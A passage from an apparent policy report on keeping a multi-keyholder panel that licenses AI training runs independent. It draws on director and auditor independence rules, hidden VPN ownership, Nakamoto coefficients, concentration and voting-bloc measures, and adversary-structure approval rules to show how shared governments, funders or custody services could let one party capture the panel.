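Company law has well-developed tests of independence. Stock exchanges use them to decide which directors are independent enough to oversee a company's managers, and regulators use them to decide who can audit its accounts. Both judge independence through questions about jobs, money and family that someone can answer from records. A licensing panel could borrow many of these questions, but it would also need to ask what its keyholders have in common.

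### Rules for company directors

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies in which one holder has more than half the votes are exempt. Under the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual*, a director with any of the following ties does not count as independent.

| Tie | What disqualifies her | Look-back period |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the company | She worked there, or a close relative was an executive officer | Three years |
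| Pay from the company | She or a close relative received more than $120,000 in any 12 months, not counting directors' fees or pensions for past work | Three years |
| The company's auditor | She works for the audit firm, or a close relative is a partner there or works on the company's audit | None for current jobs; three years if either of them worked on the audit |
| Pay committees | She or a close relative was an executive at another firm while one of the company's present executives sat on that firm's pay committee | Three years |
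| Business with her employer | In one year, her employer paid the company or received from it more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's own revenue, whichever is greater | Three financial years, current employer only |

A director's close relatives include her spouse, parents, children, siblings, most in-laws and anyone else who shares her home, apart from domestic staff. Even if she passes every test, she counts as independent only if the board, which is judging one of its own members, also decides that she has no "material relationship" with the company.

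The money limits are conventions. Nasdaq, a rival exchange, raised its limit from $100,000 to $120,000 in 2008, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2008) received no comments on the proposal. The limits can also miss serious dependence. A consultancy that earned all of its $900,000 revenue from one company would stay below the $1 million limit, although the board could still reject the consultancy's employee as a director.

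A limit on each person's income is especially weak when one source pays several people. Suppose the example panel adopted the $120,000 limit for grants, and the foundation paid D, E, G and H $110,000 a year each. All four would pass, even though the foundation would be paying $440,000 a year to people who hold four of the five keys needed to license a run.

A three-year look-back period works better for past jobs than for lasting ties, such as a foreign passport or a lifelong duty of secrecy to an intelligence service. It also cannot cover the job a keyholder hopes to get next.

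The larger problem is that these rules have a different purpose. The NYSE wants directors to be independent of management, so it does not automatically disqualify even a large shareholder. Its tests cover each director's ties to the company but not the directors' ties to one another. Nine people could all pass while sharing a government, a funder and a custody service.

### Friends on the board

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, added social ties to the usual financial and family tests of a director's independence. They studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005 and treated shared backgrounds, such as the same university, home region or military service, as signs of a tie between a director and the chief executive.

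By the usual tests, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were still independent once social ties were also counted. Companies whose boards were still independent by this broader test paid their chief executives less, and their chief executives' pay and departures followed performance more closely.

Friendship may not have caused these differences. Nobody assigned directors to companies at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. A powerful chief executive might fill the board with friends and also negotiate high pay, in which case replacing the friends might not reduce the pay. Shared backgrounds are also an imperfect sign of friendship, since two graduates of the same university may never have met.

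It also matters whom a director is close to. The University of South Carolina's *Board Social Capital and CEO Pay* summarizes research on companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. Where independent directors had long and strong ties to other board members, the chief executive's pay was more in line with shareholder returns. Friendship among keyholders might help them stand up to a developer, but it could also help a capturer who had won over one of them persuade the rest.

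Stricter tests can lead people to form ties that the tests do not cover. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, studied companies that had to make their boards more independent. Chief executives at these companies became more closely connected to the other top executives, partly through new appointments, but not at companies where the chief executive's social ties to independent directors increased instead. This suggests that one kind of connection can replace the other. If a licensing panel tested only for shared employers and funders, someone who wanted a friendly panel could choose members from one social circle.

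### Rules for auditors

American rules for company auditors are stricter in some ways. An audit firm cannot own even one share in a client, and the partner who leads the audit must hand it over after five years. The firm also cannot audit a company if that company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year.

Auditors must also declare their ties, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, the firm lists in writing every relationship that might reasonably affect its independence, discusses the likely effects with the client, and affirms in writing that it is independent. The firm is vouching for itself, but a signed statement makes it easier to prove later that it hid something. Keyholders could sign similar statements.

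On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of safety practices at developers of the most capable AI models, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, and the lead auditor must sign it.

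The Act does not define "financial interest" or set a look-back period. Read literally, its ban might not cover an auditor and a developer with the same parent company, because neither would have a stake in the other. A court might still decide that such an audit was not independent.

The developer also chooses and pays its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money when they judged a developer's safety. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organizations that could become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

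Other proposals go further than the Act. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry in either direction, and standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and having them disclose personal and professional conflicts as well as financial ones. But they oppose excluding everyone who has had a connection to an AI developer, because so few people have the necessary expertise.

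Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. In the example panel, a finding that C and D use separate custody services would lapse as soon as either changed supplier. Such changes can be hard to detect. Charnock and colleagues point out that only the developer can see many of the events that should prompt a new review, and a keyholder may likewise be the only person who knows about her new debt or second passport.

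### Six questions for keyholders

The criteria below adapt these rules to a licensing panel and add the dependencies that they leave out.

| Criterion | Question to ask | Evidence | Can an outsider check it? | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Which governments could punish her, give her orders or seize her key? | Passports, residence permits, company registrations, location of the key | Partly; company registers are often public, but passports are not | She moves, gains a nationality or moves her key, or a relevant law changes |
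| Employer and appointing body | Who can dismiss her, promote her or refuse to reappoint her? | Employment contract, appointment letter, the employer's ownership records | Usually the employer's name, less often its ultimate owner | She changes jobs, her employer gets a new owner, or her term is about to end |
| Income | Who provides more than a tenth of her household's income, or holds its large debts? | Tax returns, grant agreements, lists of investments and loans | Rarely, unless she releases her records | She receives a new grant, loan or job offer |
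| Custody and software | Whose staff, equipment or program could use her key or stop it from working? | Supplier contracts, lists of administrators, software versions, trial signatures | Partly, with permission to test the system | She changes supplier, the supplier gets a new owner, or someone updates or breaks into the software |
| Close personal ties | Which keyholders, developers or officials is she close to? | Signed declaration, interviews with people who know her, shared schools and workplaces | Only shared backgrounds, which are a weak sign | She marries or separates, or a new keyholder joins |
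| Declared commitments | Which cause, party or person would she find it hard to oppose? | Publications, donations, memberships, occasions when she opposed her own side | Her public statements, but not her private beliefs | A crisis affects the cause, or its leader takes a position on the panel's work |

A threshold of a tenth of household income is as arbitrary as the NYSE's $120,000, but it adjusts to what each keyholder earns. A fixed sum might be most of one keyholder's income and a trivial part of another's.

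The answers should be names rather than passes or fails. On the example panel, the foundation's name would appear four times under income, and X would appear six times under custody. Someone who marked each keyholder separately might pass all nine and miss both patterns. Nine keyholders form 36 pairs, so six criteria require 216 comparisons, most of which are easy with a list of names.

Few good candidates would be free of every tie, so the panel should probably disqualify people only for close ties to the developers it licenses. Other ties matter mainly when several keyholders share them.

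Publishing all the answers would help outsiders find mistakes, but it would also let a capturer learn which keyholders are in debt and which have relatives abroad. A reasonable compromise would be to publish keyholders' employers, funders and suppliers and share the more personal answers only with the checker, though choosing the checker is itself a problem.

### Why a clean check is weak evidence

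Keyholders are independent if no link exists between them. A single contract can disprove independence by showing that two keyholders have the same funder, but no collection of documents can prove it. Any list of criteria will also be incomplete. The NYSE accepts that no rule can anticipate every conflict of interest, and browser makers tried and failed to define independence for certificate logs.

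A clean check still provides some evidence of independence, and its strength depends on how likely the check was to find a link. Suppose there is a 20% chance that two keyholders share a hidden dependency, and a check would find it 70% of the time. If the check finds nothing, the chance falls to 7%. Across the panel's 36 pairs, that would still leave an average of two or three hidden links. If someone had concealed the dependency so well that the check would find it only 20% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance only to 17%.

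In the extreme case, several keyholders are the same person. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied this problem in computer networks that spread work among many participants for protection. One participant can control a large part of such a network by inventing enough false identities. Douceur showed that this is always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

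Without that authority, a network can only give its participants tests, such as a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing power. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve ten puzzles at once and pass as ten people. If the network tests participants at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create as many identities as he likes. The tests would therefore work only if everyone had similar resources and were tested at the same time.

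A central authority prevents Sybil attacks only if it can tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for this, and that in practice someone has to check identities manually or in person. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

A checker can use passports to confirm that a panel's nine named keyholders are different people, but one person could still be directing all of them. Organizations are harder to check because one owner can register several companies. If companies held the panel's keys, or supplied services to the people who did, the checker would have to find out who controlled each company.

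### Finding the hidden owners of VPN apps

Researchers have uncovered such arrangements among virtual private networks (VPNs), services that send a user's internet traffic through their own servers. A VPN's operator may be able to see that traffic, so users need to know who runs it. In *Hidden Links*, Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025) started with the 100 most downloaded VPN apps and dropped those from American providers, leaving 50. They chose 13 providers that looked as though they might be related and examined 21 of their apps.

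Ten of the 13 providers fell into three families, whose apps had more than 700 million downloads in total. Social media revealed nothing useful, and the providers had kept their details out of the public records of website owners. Company websites, business filings and the apps' code were more helpful. For example, filings listed Chinese addresses for providers that said they were in Singapore.

In the first family, three supposedly separate providers used nearly identical code, and a file in their apps named the other providers' products. The apps also contained built-in passwords. Mixon-Baca and colleagues recorded which servers each app used, then connected to all of them with the same login details, which showed that the three providers shared servers. The apps in the second family used the same set of server addresses. In the third, two apps contained the same secret key and an oddly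 named file that the researchers could not find anywhere else.

Some of these clues are stronger than others. A provider might copy a competitor's privacy policy, and two providers might unknowingly hire the same programmer. If one provider's password opens another's servers, an innocent explanation is much harder to find. Even that does not prove common ownership, because both might rent from the same supplier. The difference would hardly matter to a licensing panel, since a supplier that could use several members' keys would be a capture point whoever owned it.

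The apps with hidden links also shared weaknesses. Anyone who extracted a built-in password from one of the affected apps could decrypt the traffic of other people whose apps used the same password. A user who switched to a supposedly different provider for safety might have ended up with an app that had the same flaw.

The study cannot show how common hidden ownership is, because the researchers deliberately chose suspicious providers. They found no links among the other three, but that does not prove those three were independent. The method also relies on operators being careless or frugal. Mixon-Baca and colleagues suggest that the operators reused code and servers because it was cheaper and easier. A government that wanted to hide its control of several keyholders could afford separate code and servers for each. Undeclared groups of relays in the Tor network present a similar problem.

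Unlike these researchers, a licensing panel could require its members and suppliers to cooperate. It could ask each keyholder's administrators to try to sign a harmless message with the other members' keys. At Ronin, such a test would have exposed the leftover permission before the thief used it.

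## Measuring how many separate captures a set of keyholders withstands

Once a checker knows what each keyholder depends on, she can count how many separate captures would give someone control of the panel. The usual measure is the Nakamoto coefficient, which comes from cryptocurrency and is the smallest number of entities that someone must control to control the whole system.

### The Nakamoto coefficient

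To calculate the coefficient, Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), first list a cryptocurrency's essential subsystems, such as the miners who add transactions to its ledger and the software its computers run. For each subsystem, they find the fewest entities that together make up 51% of it. The smallest of these numbers is the coefficient for the whole cryptocurrency, because an attacker can pick the weakest subsystem.

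"Quantifying Decentralization" (2017) examined six subsystems of Bitcoin and Ethereum and counted the fewest parties an attacker would have to compromise to control most of any one subsystem. The count was 1 for both networks. Most computers on each network ran the same program (76% on Ethereum), so anyone who compromised that program could compromise most of the network.

Srinivasan and Lee allow thresholds other than 51%. On the example panel, the threshold is five of the nine keys, both for authorizing and for blocking. The table groups the keys in four ways, and its last two columns show other common measures of concentration.

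| Keys grouped by | Keys in each group | Captures needed for five keys | Inverse sum of squared shares | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 1 each | 5 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Funder | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 0.28 |
| Government | 5, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| Custody service | 6, 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

A capturer would need to capture five employers, or two funders (the foundation and any one other). Capturing the US government or custody service X alone would also be enough, so the panel's coefficient is 1. A panel with a coefficient of 3 could lose two capture points and still hold out.

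If authorizing and blocking take different numbers of keys, each needs its own coefficient. Under a 7-of-9 rule, a capturer working through governments would need to capture two, the American and the British, to authorize a run, but could block it by capturing only the American government. Authorizing and blocking should also be measured separately when votes have unequal weight. In Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, the United States holds 52% of the votes, so the coefficient is 1 for every decision that takes a simple majority. Major decisions also need the approval of six founders, so the coefficient is at least 6 for passing them but still 1 for blocking them.

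The coefficient treats all captures as equally hard. Service X and the US government each count as one capture, although bribing an administrator might be enough to capture X. The difficulty also depends on who is attempting the capture. The US government already controls its own decisions, but a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to control them.

### Deciding what counts as one entity

The same nine people give a coefficient of 5 if the checker counts employers and 1 if the checker counts governments. The coefficient is therefore only as reliable as the decision about what counts as one entity, and published figures do not always use the same definition.

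*Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022) lists coefficients for networks in which participants called validators put up money as a deposit. On most of these networks, validators with a third of the deposits can halt the network. On Binance's network, it took seven validators to reach a third, but Binance controlled three of them. The paper counts those three as one, so it lists the coefficient as 5. For Ethereum's new deposit-based network it lists 12, but this is a count of nodes, and only four depositors stood behind them. If the paper had merged these nodes as it merged Binance's validators, Ethereum's coefficient would have been at most 4.

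The choice of subsystems matters just as much, as Srinivasan and Lee admit. Ethereum's coefficient is 1 if its founder counts as an essential subsystem. Bitcoin's was also 1 if one grouped miners by country, because more than half of mining took place in China at the time. The right list of subsystems also changes as a system changes. In *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum*, Brown dropped miners and developers from the original list and added newer participants, such as the builders who assemble most of Ethereum's blocks.

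Brown gives the builders less weight because validators can assemble blocks themselves if the builders fail. A fallback like this would help a licensing panel only against blocking. If X stopped signing, its six customers could use backup copies of their keys, but the copies would not stop X from signing without permission.

Harding, in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, objected to the whole approach soon after it appeared, arguing that much of the data was self-reported and easy to fake. One person can hold a fortune at a thousand addresses, for example, and miners choose the names on their blocks. Harding also thought that Bitcoin would be safer if nobody could measure these things, because a miner who can be counted can also be found and attacked. He added that a miner with much less than half of the computing power can sometimes reverse recent payments if he is willing to spend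 money on it, a danger that a count based on majorities leaves out.

Harding's last complaint was that some of the subsystems had little to do with security. Srinivasan and Lee treated Bitcoin's dependence on one program as its greatest weakness, but Harding thought that rival programs would give reviewers more code to check and might accidentally split the network. In the Liquid theft, one program's error let the attacker through and a second version only split the network, which supports both views.

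Nobody can observe Bitcoin miners' computing power directly, so researchers infer it from the number of blocks each miner produces, which depends partly on luck. Milad, Karakostas and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains*, tested how much this matters. Bitcoin's miners produce about 146 blocks a day. A few leading miners would need to produce at least 84 of these (58%) for a day's data to show convincingly that they have more than half of the power. More than half of the daily estimates for Bitcoin failed this test, but with a week of data about 80% passed.

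Milad and colleagues recommend using at least seven days of data and reporting a range. Srinivasan and Lee put the coefficient for Bitcoin mining at 5 from a single day's blocks, but that day's data could not rule out 4. Single figures also tended to be too high, which makes a system look safer than it is. In a sample covering two weeks and five cryptocurrencies, 44% of them could plausibly have been lower and none higher.

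A licensing panel can count its keys exactly, so it avoids this problem as long as it uses contracts and passports to identify links between keyholders. The problem returns when someone tries to infer those links from how keyholders vote.

### Measures of concentration

Economists have older ways to measure concentration, and they can make the example panel look safer than it is. Competition authorities add up the squares of firms' market shares to get the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. One divided by that sum is the number of equal-sized firms that would be equally concentrated. For the panel's governments, the calculation is:

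1 / ((5/9)² + (2/9)² + (1/9)² + (1/9)²) = 81/31 ≈ 2.6

One government has power over five keys, so capturing it is enough, though "2.6 independent governments" might suggest that a capturer needs at least two. The index can also rank two panels in the wrong order. If one government has five keys and four others have one each, the effective number is 2.8 and one capture is enough. If three governments have four, four and one, the effective number is only 2.5, yet a capturer needs two governments.

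This is one of a family of measures known as Hill numbers:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here pᵢ is the share of group i, and a higher q gives more weight to the largest groups. At q = 2, D is the inverse sum of squares. As q approaches 1, D becomes a measure based on Shannon entropy, which is 3.2 for the panel's governments. The entropy itself, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, describes how hard it is to predict which group a randomly chosen key belongs to. As q grows without limit, D approaches one divided by the largest share, or 1.8. This limit does give the right answer for a 5-of-9 rule if the reader knows that any value of 1.8 or less means a single capture is enough.

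The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is worse for this purpose. It runs from 0, when all groups are the same size, towards 1, when one group has nearly everything. By this measure the panel's custody services (0.17) are less concentrated than its governments (0.36), although X holds more keys than any government can reach. If all nine members used X, the coefficient would be 0, because there would be no other group to compare it with. Srinivasan and Lee devised the Nakamoto coefficient partly because of a similar fault. In their example, taking over a market of 1,000 exchanges with a Gini coefficient of 0.8 might require 57 captures, while taking over 10 miners with a lower coefficient of 0.7 might require only three.

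These averages can also fail to show that one voter dominates. If one country had 52% of the votes and 48 others had 1% each, the inverse sum of squares would be 3.6, but that country alone would decide every vote that requires a simple majority.

### Capture points of different kinds

The Nakamoto coefficient is calculated for one kind of dependency at a time, but a capturer can combine them. Suppose one funder pays three members of a different nine-member panel, one government has power over three others, and the members have no other dependencies in common. Getting five keys takes three captures whether the members are grouped by funder or by government. But someone who captured both the funder and the government would have six keys after two captures.

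The remedy is to search all the combinations of capture points. Florian, Henningsen and colleagues (2020), in *The Sum of Its Parts*, did something similar for Stellar, a payment network in which each computer chooses which others it will wait for before it accepts a transaction. The researchers used these choices to find every quorum, meaning any group whose members can reach agreement without anyone else. They then searched for the minimal blocking sets, the smallest groups with a member in every quorum.

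They separately looked for splitting sets, groups that contain every member two quorums share and could get those quorums to accept conflicting records. Under a k-of-n rule, the smallest splitting set has 2k − n members, or one member for the example panel. If A to D sign one version of the safety rules, F to I sign another, and E dishonestly signs both, each version has five valid signatures.

A blocking set can also shrink when members depend on one another. In a hypothetical example by Florian and colleagues, most of seven computers need agreement from any five, so the network looks able to survive two failures. But one computer cannot proceed without a particular other computer. If that other computer fails, the first one stops, a third then stops because too few are left for it to proceed, and only four remain. On the example panel, if four members never signed until A had checked the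 technical report, A could block any run alone.

By February 2020, seven organizations formed the core of the Stellar network. If five of them had to agree, as a two-thirds rule implies, three could have blocked a transaction. Florian and colleagues also grouped the network's computers by hosting company in a snapshot from November 2020, and found that one large cloud provider could have blocked transactions by itself. They suggest grouping by country as well. The method finds only links that someone has thought to record, so it would have missed a shared funder, for example.

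This kind of search becomes exponentially slower as a network grows, but nine keyholders have only 512 possible subsets, and a laptop can check them all. For the example panel, it gives the following combinations:

| What the capturer controls | Keys obtained | Captures |
|---|---|---|
| US government | A, B, C, D, E | 1 |
| Service X | A, B, D, E, G, I | 1 |
| Foundation and UK government | D, E, F, G, H | 2 |
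| Foundation and service Y | C, D, E, F, G, H | 2 |
| Foundation and any one of A, B, C, F or I | D, E, G, H and one more | 2 |
| Service Y, UK government and Indian government | C, F, G, H, I | 3 |

The foundation is part of every two-capture combination that includes neither X nor the US government. If the panel dealt with X and the American majority but left the foundation's grants in place, it would still fall after two captures. The panel's designers could not have learned this from the coefficient of 1.

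### Partial similarity

So far, two keyholders either share a capture point or they don't. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species, since a forest with ten kinds of pine is less diverse than one with ten unrelated trees. Leinster and Cobbold proposed a solution in 2012, which *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies to places in AI-generated pictures. They extended the Hill number by adding a similarity zᵢⱼ for each pair:

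D = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

In the usual version, zᵢⱼ ranges from 0 for a pair with nothing in common to 1 for a pair identical in every relevant respect. If different species have nothing in common, the result is the ordinary Hill number. Any similarity between them lowers it. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes the result as the effective number of completely dissimilar species.

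If each of the panel's nine keyholders has a share of 1/9 and q is 2, the formula simplifies to one divided by the average similarity over all pairs, including each keyholder paired with herself. Similarity can be defined as the fraction of the panel's four columns (country, employer, funder and custody service) in which two keyholders match. A and B, for example, match on country and custody service, so their similarity is 0.5. This definition gives the panel an effective number of 3.1. But a capturer may need only one shared dependency, so one could also argue for a similarity of 1 whenever two keyholders match in any column. That applies to 26 of the 36 pairs of different keyholders and lowers the effective number to 1.3.

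The two cases differ only in the scoring rule. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a common way to convert a distance d between two items into a similarity, e^(−ud), but the user still has to pick the scaling factor u. By varying u, someone could give the example panel any effective number between 1 and 9. The measure is more useful for comparing candidates for one seat under a scoring rule the panel fixed beforehand. It would be a poor safety test because it averages over pairs, so it cannot show that one service holds six of the keys.

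### Voting-Bloc Entropy

Other measures infer links between people from what they want or how they vote. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) proposed one for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). These organizations run by rules on a blockchain, and their members usually have votes in proportion to the tokens they own. Counting accounts in a DAO is misleading because one owner can have many accounts and different owners can have the same interests.

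Voting-Bloc Entropy groups members with similar interests into blocs before it measures concentration. In the first version, two members belong to the same bloc if, in every vote, they would gain from the same outcome or both care little which outcome wins. The score is −log₂ of the largest bloc's share of the tokens. It is 0 if one bloc holds all the tokens and 1 if the largest bloc holds half, so a score below 1 means that one bloc has a majority.

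On the example panel, if the foundation's four grantees form a bloc and everyone else stands alone, the score is 1.17. If C comes to share their interests, the score falls only to 0.85, even though the bloc now has five keys and no longer needs anyone else.

Nobody can observe members' interests directly. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from voting records, ten proposals at a time. The paper tests the estimate on Uniswap, a DAO that holds a preliminary vote to build consensus before its binding one. If the measure works, it should show more agreement in the binding votes. It did, with an average score of 0.66 compared with 0.78 in the preliminary votes (lower scores mean more agreement).

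Across all its votes, Uniswap averaged 0.74, which corresponds to a largest bloc with about 60% of the tokens. Its Nakamoto coefficient was 28 when the researchers counted accounts. The gap between these figures is weak evidence that a bloc controls Uniswap. The researchers had the program sort voters into exactly three groups, to match yes, no and abstain, so the largest group would have had at least a third of the tokens even if every voter had been independent. Average turnout was also below 10%, and many members of the largest bloc may simply not have voted.

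The Uniswap test also shows only that the measure detects agreement. Members may have agreed in the second round because the first had removed bad proposals. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving less weight to proposals that nearly everyone likes, such as security fixes. A licensing panel would need a similar adjustment for plainly safe runs. It would also have to vote on each question separately, because voting on a package hides disagreements about its parts.

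### The Supreme Court's 4.68 justices

In 2003 the mathematician Lawrence Sirovich estimated how many independent justices would be equivalent to the nine on the US Supreme Court. He used 468 decisions from 1994 to 2002, according to The Washington Post's *Supreme Court Independence, by the Numbers*. Edelman's *The Dimension of the Supreme Court* explains that Sirovich recorded which justices were in the majority in each case, counted how often each pattern occurred, and calculated the Shannon entropy of the patterns.

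If nine justices voted by tossing coins, all 256 possible patterns would be equally likely and the entropy would be 8. Sirovich added 1 so that nine coin-tossers would count as nine justices and a court that always voted the same way would count as one. The real court's entropy was 3.68, so it was equivalent to 4.68 independent justices. This calculation differs from the effective number based on correlated errors, and the two can give different results.

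The result depends heavily on what counts as a vote. Sirovich left out 30% of cases because the votes were incomplete or ambiguous, for example when a justice had voted differently on different parts of a case. Edelman thought such cases were part of the variety Sirovich wanted to measure. He also noted that justices can agree on who wins for different reasons. When he counted which justices had signed the same opinion, the court was equivalent to 6.87 independent justices. He thought this might be too high, and would have accepted the average of the two figures.

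Unanimous decisions made up 47% of the total. According to The Washington Post, Sirovich suggested that they were "no-brainers", and his own figure rose to 6.2 without them. But *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court* (2013) found little indication that unanimous cases are a special class of easy ones, so leaving them out is hard to justify.

The justices clearly did not vote independently. *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, which covers courts from 1953 to 2004, found justices easier to predict than they would be on an ideal court whose members' votes were uncorrelated. The correlation could simply reflect a shared legal philosophy, and neither method can distinguish that from outside pressure.

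Edelman pointed out a more serious limitation. Entropy would be zero for a court that was unanimous in every case, but also for one on which the same five justices outvoted the same four every time. On a licensing panel, the first pattern might mean that all the applications were plainly safe, while the second might mean that someone had captured five keyholders. A high score doesn't guarantee quality either, since justices who voted by tossing coins would score highest.

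A licensing panel would also have too few votes to use this method. If it had made 20 decisions, it could have shown at most 20 different patterns, which limits the entropy to log₂ 20, or about 4.3. Nine independent keyholders would then count as no more than 5.3. They would need at least 256 decisions to score nine, which would take about 50 years at five decisions a year.

A panel could still use its voting record to look for links missing from its documents, but the record will not show a link that nobody has used yet, such as the one through service X. A capturer who controlled five keys and was saving them for one dangerous run could let their owners vote as they liked until then, and the panel would score well on every measure based on voting.

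## Approval rules that take account of who can fall together

A threshold rule requires a certain number of signatures, regardless of who made them. Under the example panel's 5-of-9 rule, signatures from five keyholders who all answer to the US government are enough for approval, just as they would be from five people with nothing in common. A more detailed rule can reject the five who answer to the same government and still accept the five with nothing in common.

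### Listing the groups that might fall together

The designers of such a rule first list every group of keyholders that a single capture might compromise. Cryptographers call this list an adversary structure. Smith and Stiglic (2018), in *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures*, describe it as all the coalitions that a system can tolerate while staying secure, building on Hirt and Maurer (1997). Any part of a listed group also counts as listed, since someone who can capture five keyholders can also capture three of them.

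On the example panel, the largest listed groups are A, B, D, E, G and I (service X); A to E (the US government); D, E, G and H (the foundation); and C, F and H (service Y). A good rule should prevent any listed group from authorizing a run by itself and let the panel still authorize runs after losing any one of these groups. The 5-of-9 rule does neither, because service X and the US government each control at least five keys.

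An ordinary threshold is the special case in which the list of groups that could fall together contains every group up to a certain size. A 5-of-9 rule suits a panel that might lose any four keyholders but never five. *Full Design of Dependable Third Party Services* (Cachin, Kursawe and Poritz, 2002) considers that kind of assumption appropriate for independent failures but not for malicious ones.

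The idea grew out of secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces so that only certain groups of people can rebuild it. In 1987 Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed how to do this for any sensible choice of groups, but with n people, each might need to hold around 2ⁿ pieces. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, found a method that often needs far fewer. They write the rule as a formula made of "and", "or" and thresholds, then divide the secret one step at a time. If A and B must cooperate, A gets a random number and B gets the secret minus that number. If either is enough, both get the secret. Some rules still need an impractical number of pieces. A panel whose members each have a complete key avoids this problem, because the machine that checks their signatures can also check the rule.

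Giving some people more votes than others cannot reproduce every approval rule. Benaloh and Leichter prove this with a rule under which A and B can open a secret together, and so can C and D, but no other pair can. Whichever of A and B has more votes must have at least half the number needed, and the same is true of C and D. Those two could then open the secret together, which the rule forbids.

### Sixteen servers in four places

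Cachin applied this approach to computer networks in *Distributing Trust on the Internet* (2001). His example, which Alpos and Cachin (2020), in *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, work through in detail, has 16 servers in four locations. They run four operating systems, with one server for each combination. An attacker might seize a whole location and also exploit a flaw in one operating system:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
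|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Location 2 | Lost | Working | Working | Working |
| Location 3 | Lost | Working | Working | Working |
| Location 4 | Lost | Working | Working | Working |

Seven servers are lost, but the other nine can continue because the rule lets a group act if it has at least three servers in each of three locations and at least three running each of three operating systems.

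These servers keep shared records, so dishonest ones might get two groups to accept conflicting versions, as could happen on Stellar. To prevent this, any two groups large enough to act must share an honest server, which is possible only if no three listed groups together cover all the servers. Cachin's example passes this test because three attacks of the kind in the table can remove at most three locations and three operating systems, which always leaves at least one server.

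With 16 servers, a rule based only on the number of servers could give the same guarantee against any five failures. Tolerating any seven would take 22 servers.

Cachin's rule handles the failures on its list better than a rule that counts servers, but it can handle others worse. Suppose four servers turn dishonest, and they are at two locations and run the same two operating systems at each. Two groups of nine servers could have only those four in common, and the four could tell each group something different. A rule that counts servers would withstand this attack.

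### Participants who fear different failures

Everyone in Cachin's example accepts the same list. Participants in Stellar and XRP Ledger, a similar payment network, make their own choices, but each network works properly only if those choices are compatible. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (Senn and Cachin, 2025) reports that companies and communities linked to the networks therefore publish recommended lists, and that the result resembles a centralized system. Whoever writes a widely used list could become a capture point.

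Senn and Cachin propose letting each participant choose which attribute to worry about, such as operating system or location. A participant who worries about location can tolerate the loss of everyone at just under a third of the locations, plus just under a sixth of the participants at each of the others. They prove that all possible choices are compatible, so participants don't have to coordinate in advance.

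For example, suppose there are 28 participants, one for each combination of four operating systems and seven locations. A participant who worries about operating systems can tolerate the failure of all seven participants using one system and one participant using each of the other three, ten in total. A participant who worries about locations can tolerate the failure of all eight participants at two locations. A rule that only counted failures would tolerate any nine. The advantage over counting grows with the size of the network. In very large networks, the tolerable share of failures approaches four ninths, compared with one third for counting.

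A participant who worries about the wrong attribute may lose the protection. The design also requires at least four values of each attribute and exactly one participant for every combination of attribute values. It generally needs 25 or more participants to improve on counting, so a panel of nine is too small. An AI chip must apply one rule to every licence, so if some keyholders feared governments and others feared custody services, the rule would have to guard against both.

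### A new rule for the panel

Suppose the example panel keeps its threshold of five but also requires the signatures to come from at least three countries and both custody services. The US government's five keys come from one country, and service X's six come from one service, so neither can authorize a run alone. Chrome similarly requires website certificates to come with proof from logs run by two different operators.

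The minimum number of captures needed to authorize a run therefore rises from one to two. The US government and service Y, for instance, are enough together because they control seven keys from three countries and both services. The new rule doesn't make authorization harder for the foundation, which still needs only one more key because its four grantees already cover three countries and both services.

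The panel could not get the same result by giving members different numbers of votes. The new rule accepts A, B, C, G and I, and also D, E, F, H and I, so those two groups must have at least twice the required votes between them. But the same ten signatures, counting I's twice, also make up two groups that the rule rejects, X's six customers and C, F, H and I. Those two groups must have less than twice the required votes between them, which contradicts the first total.

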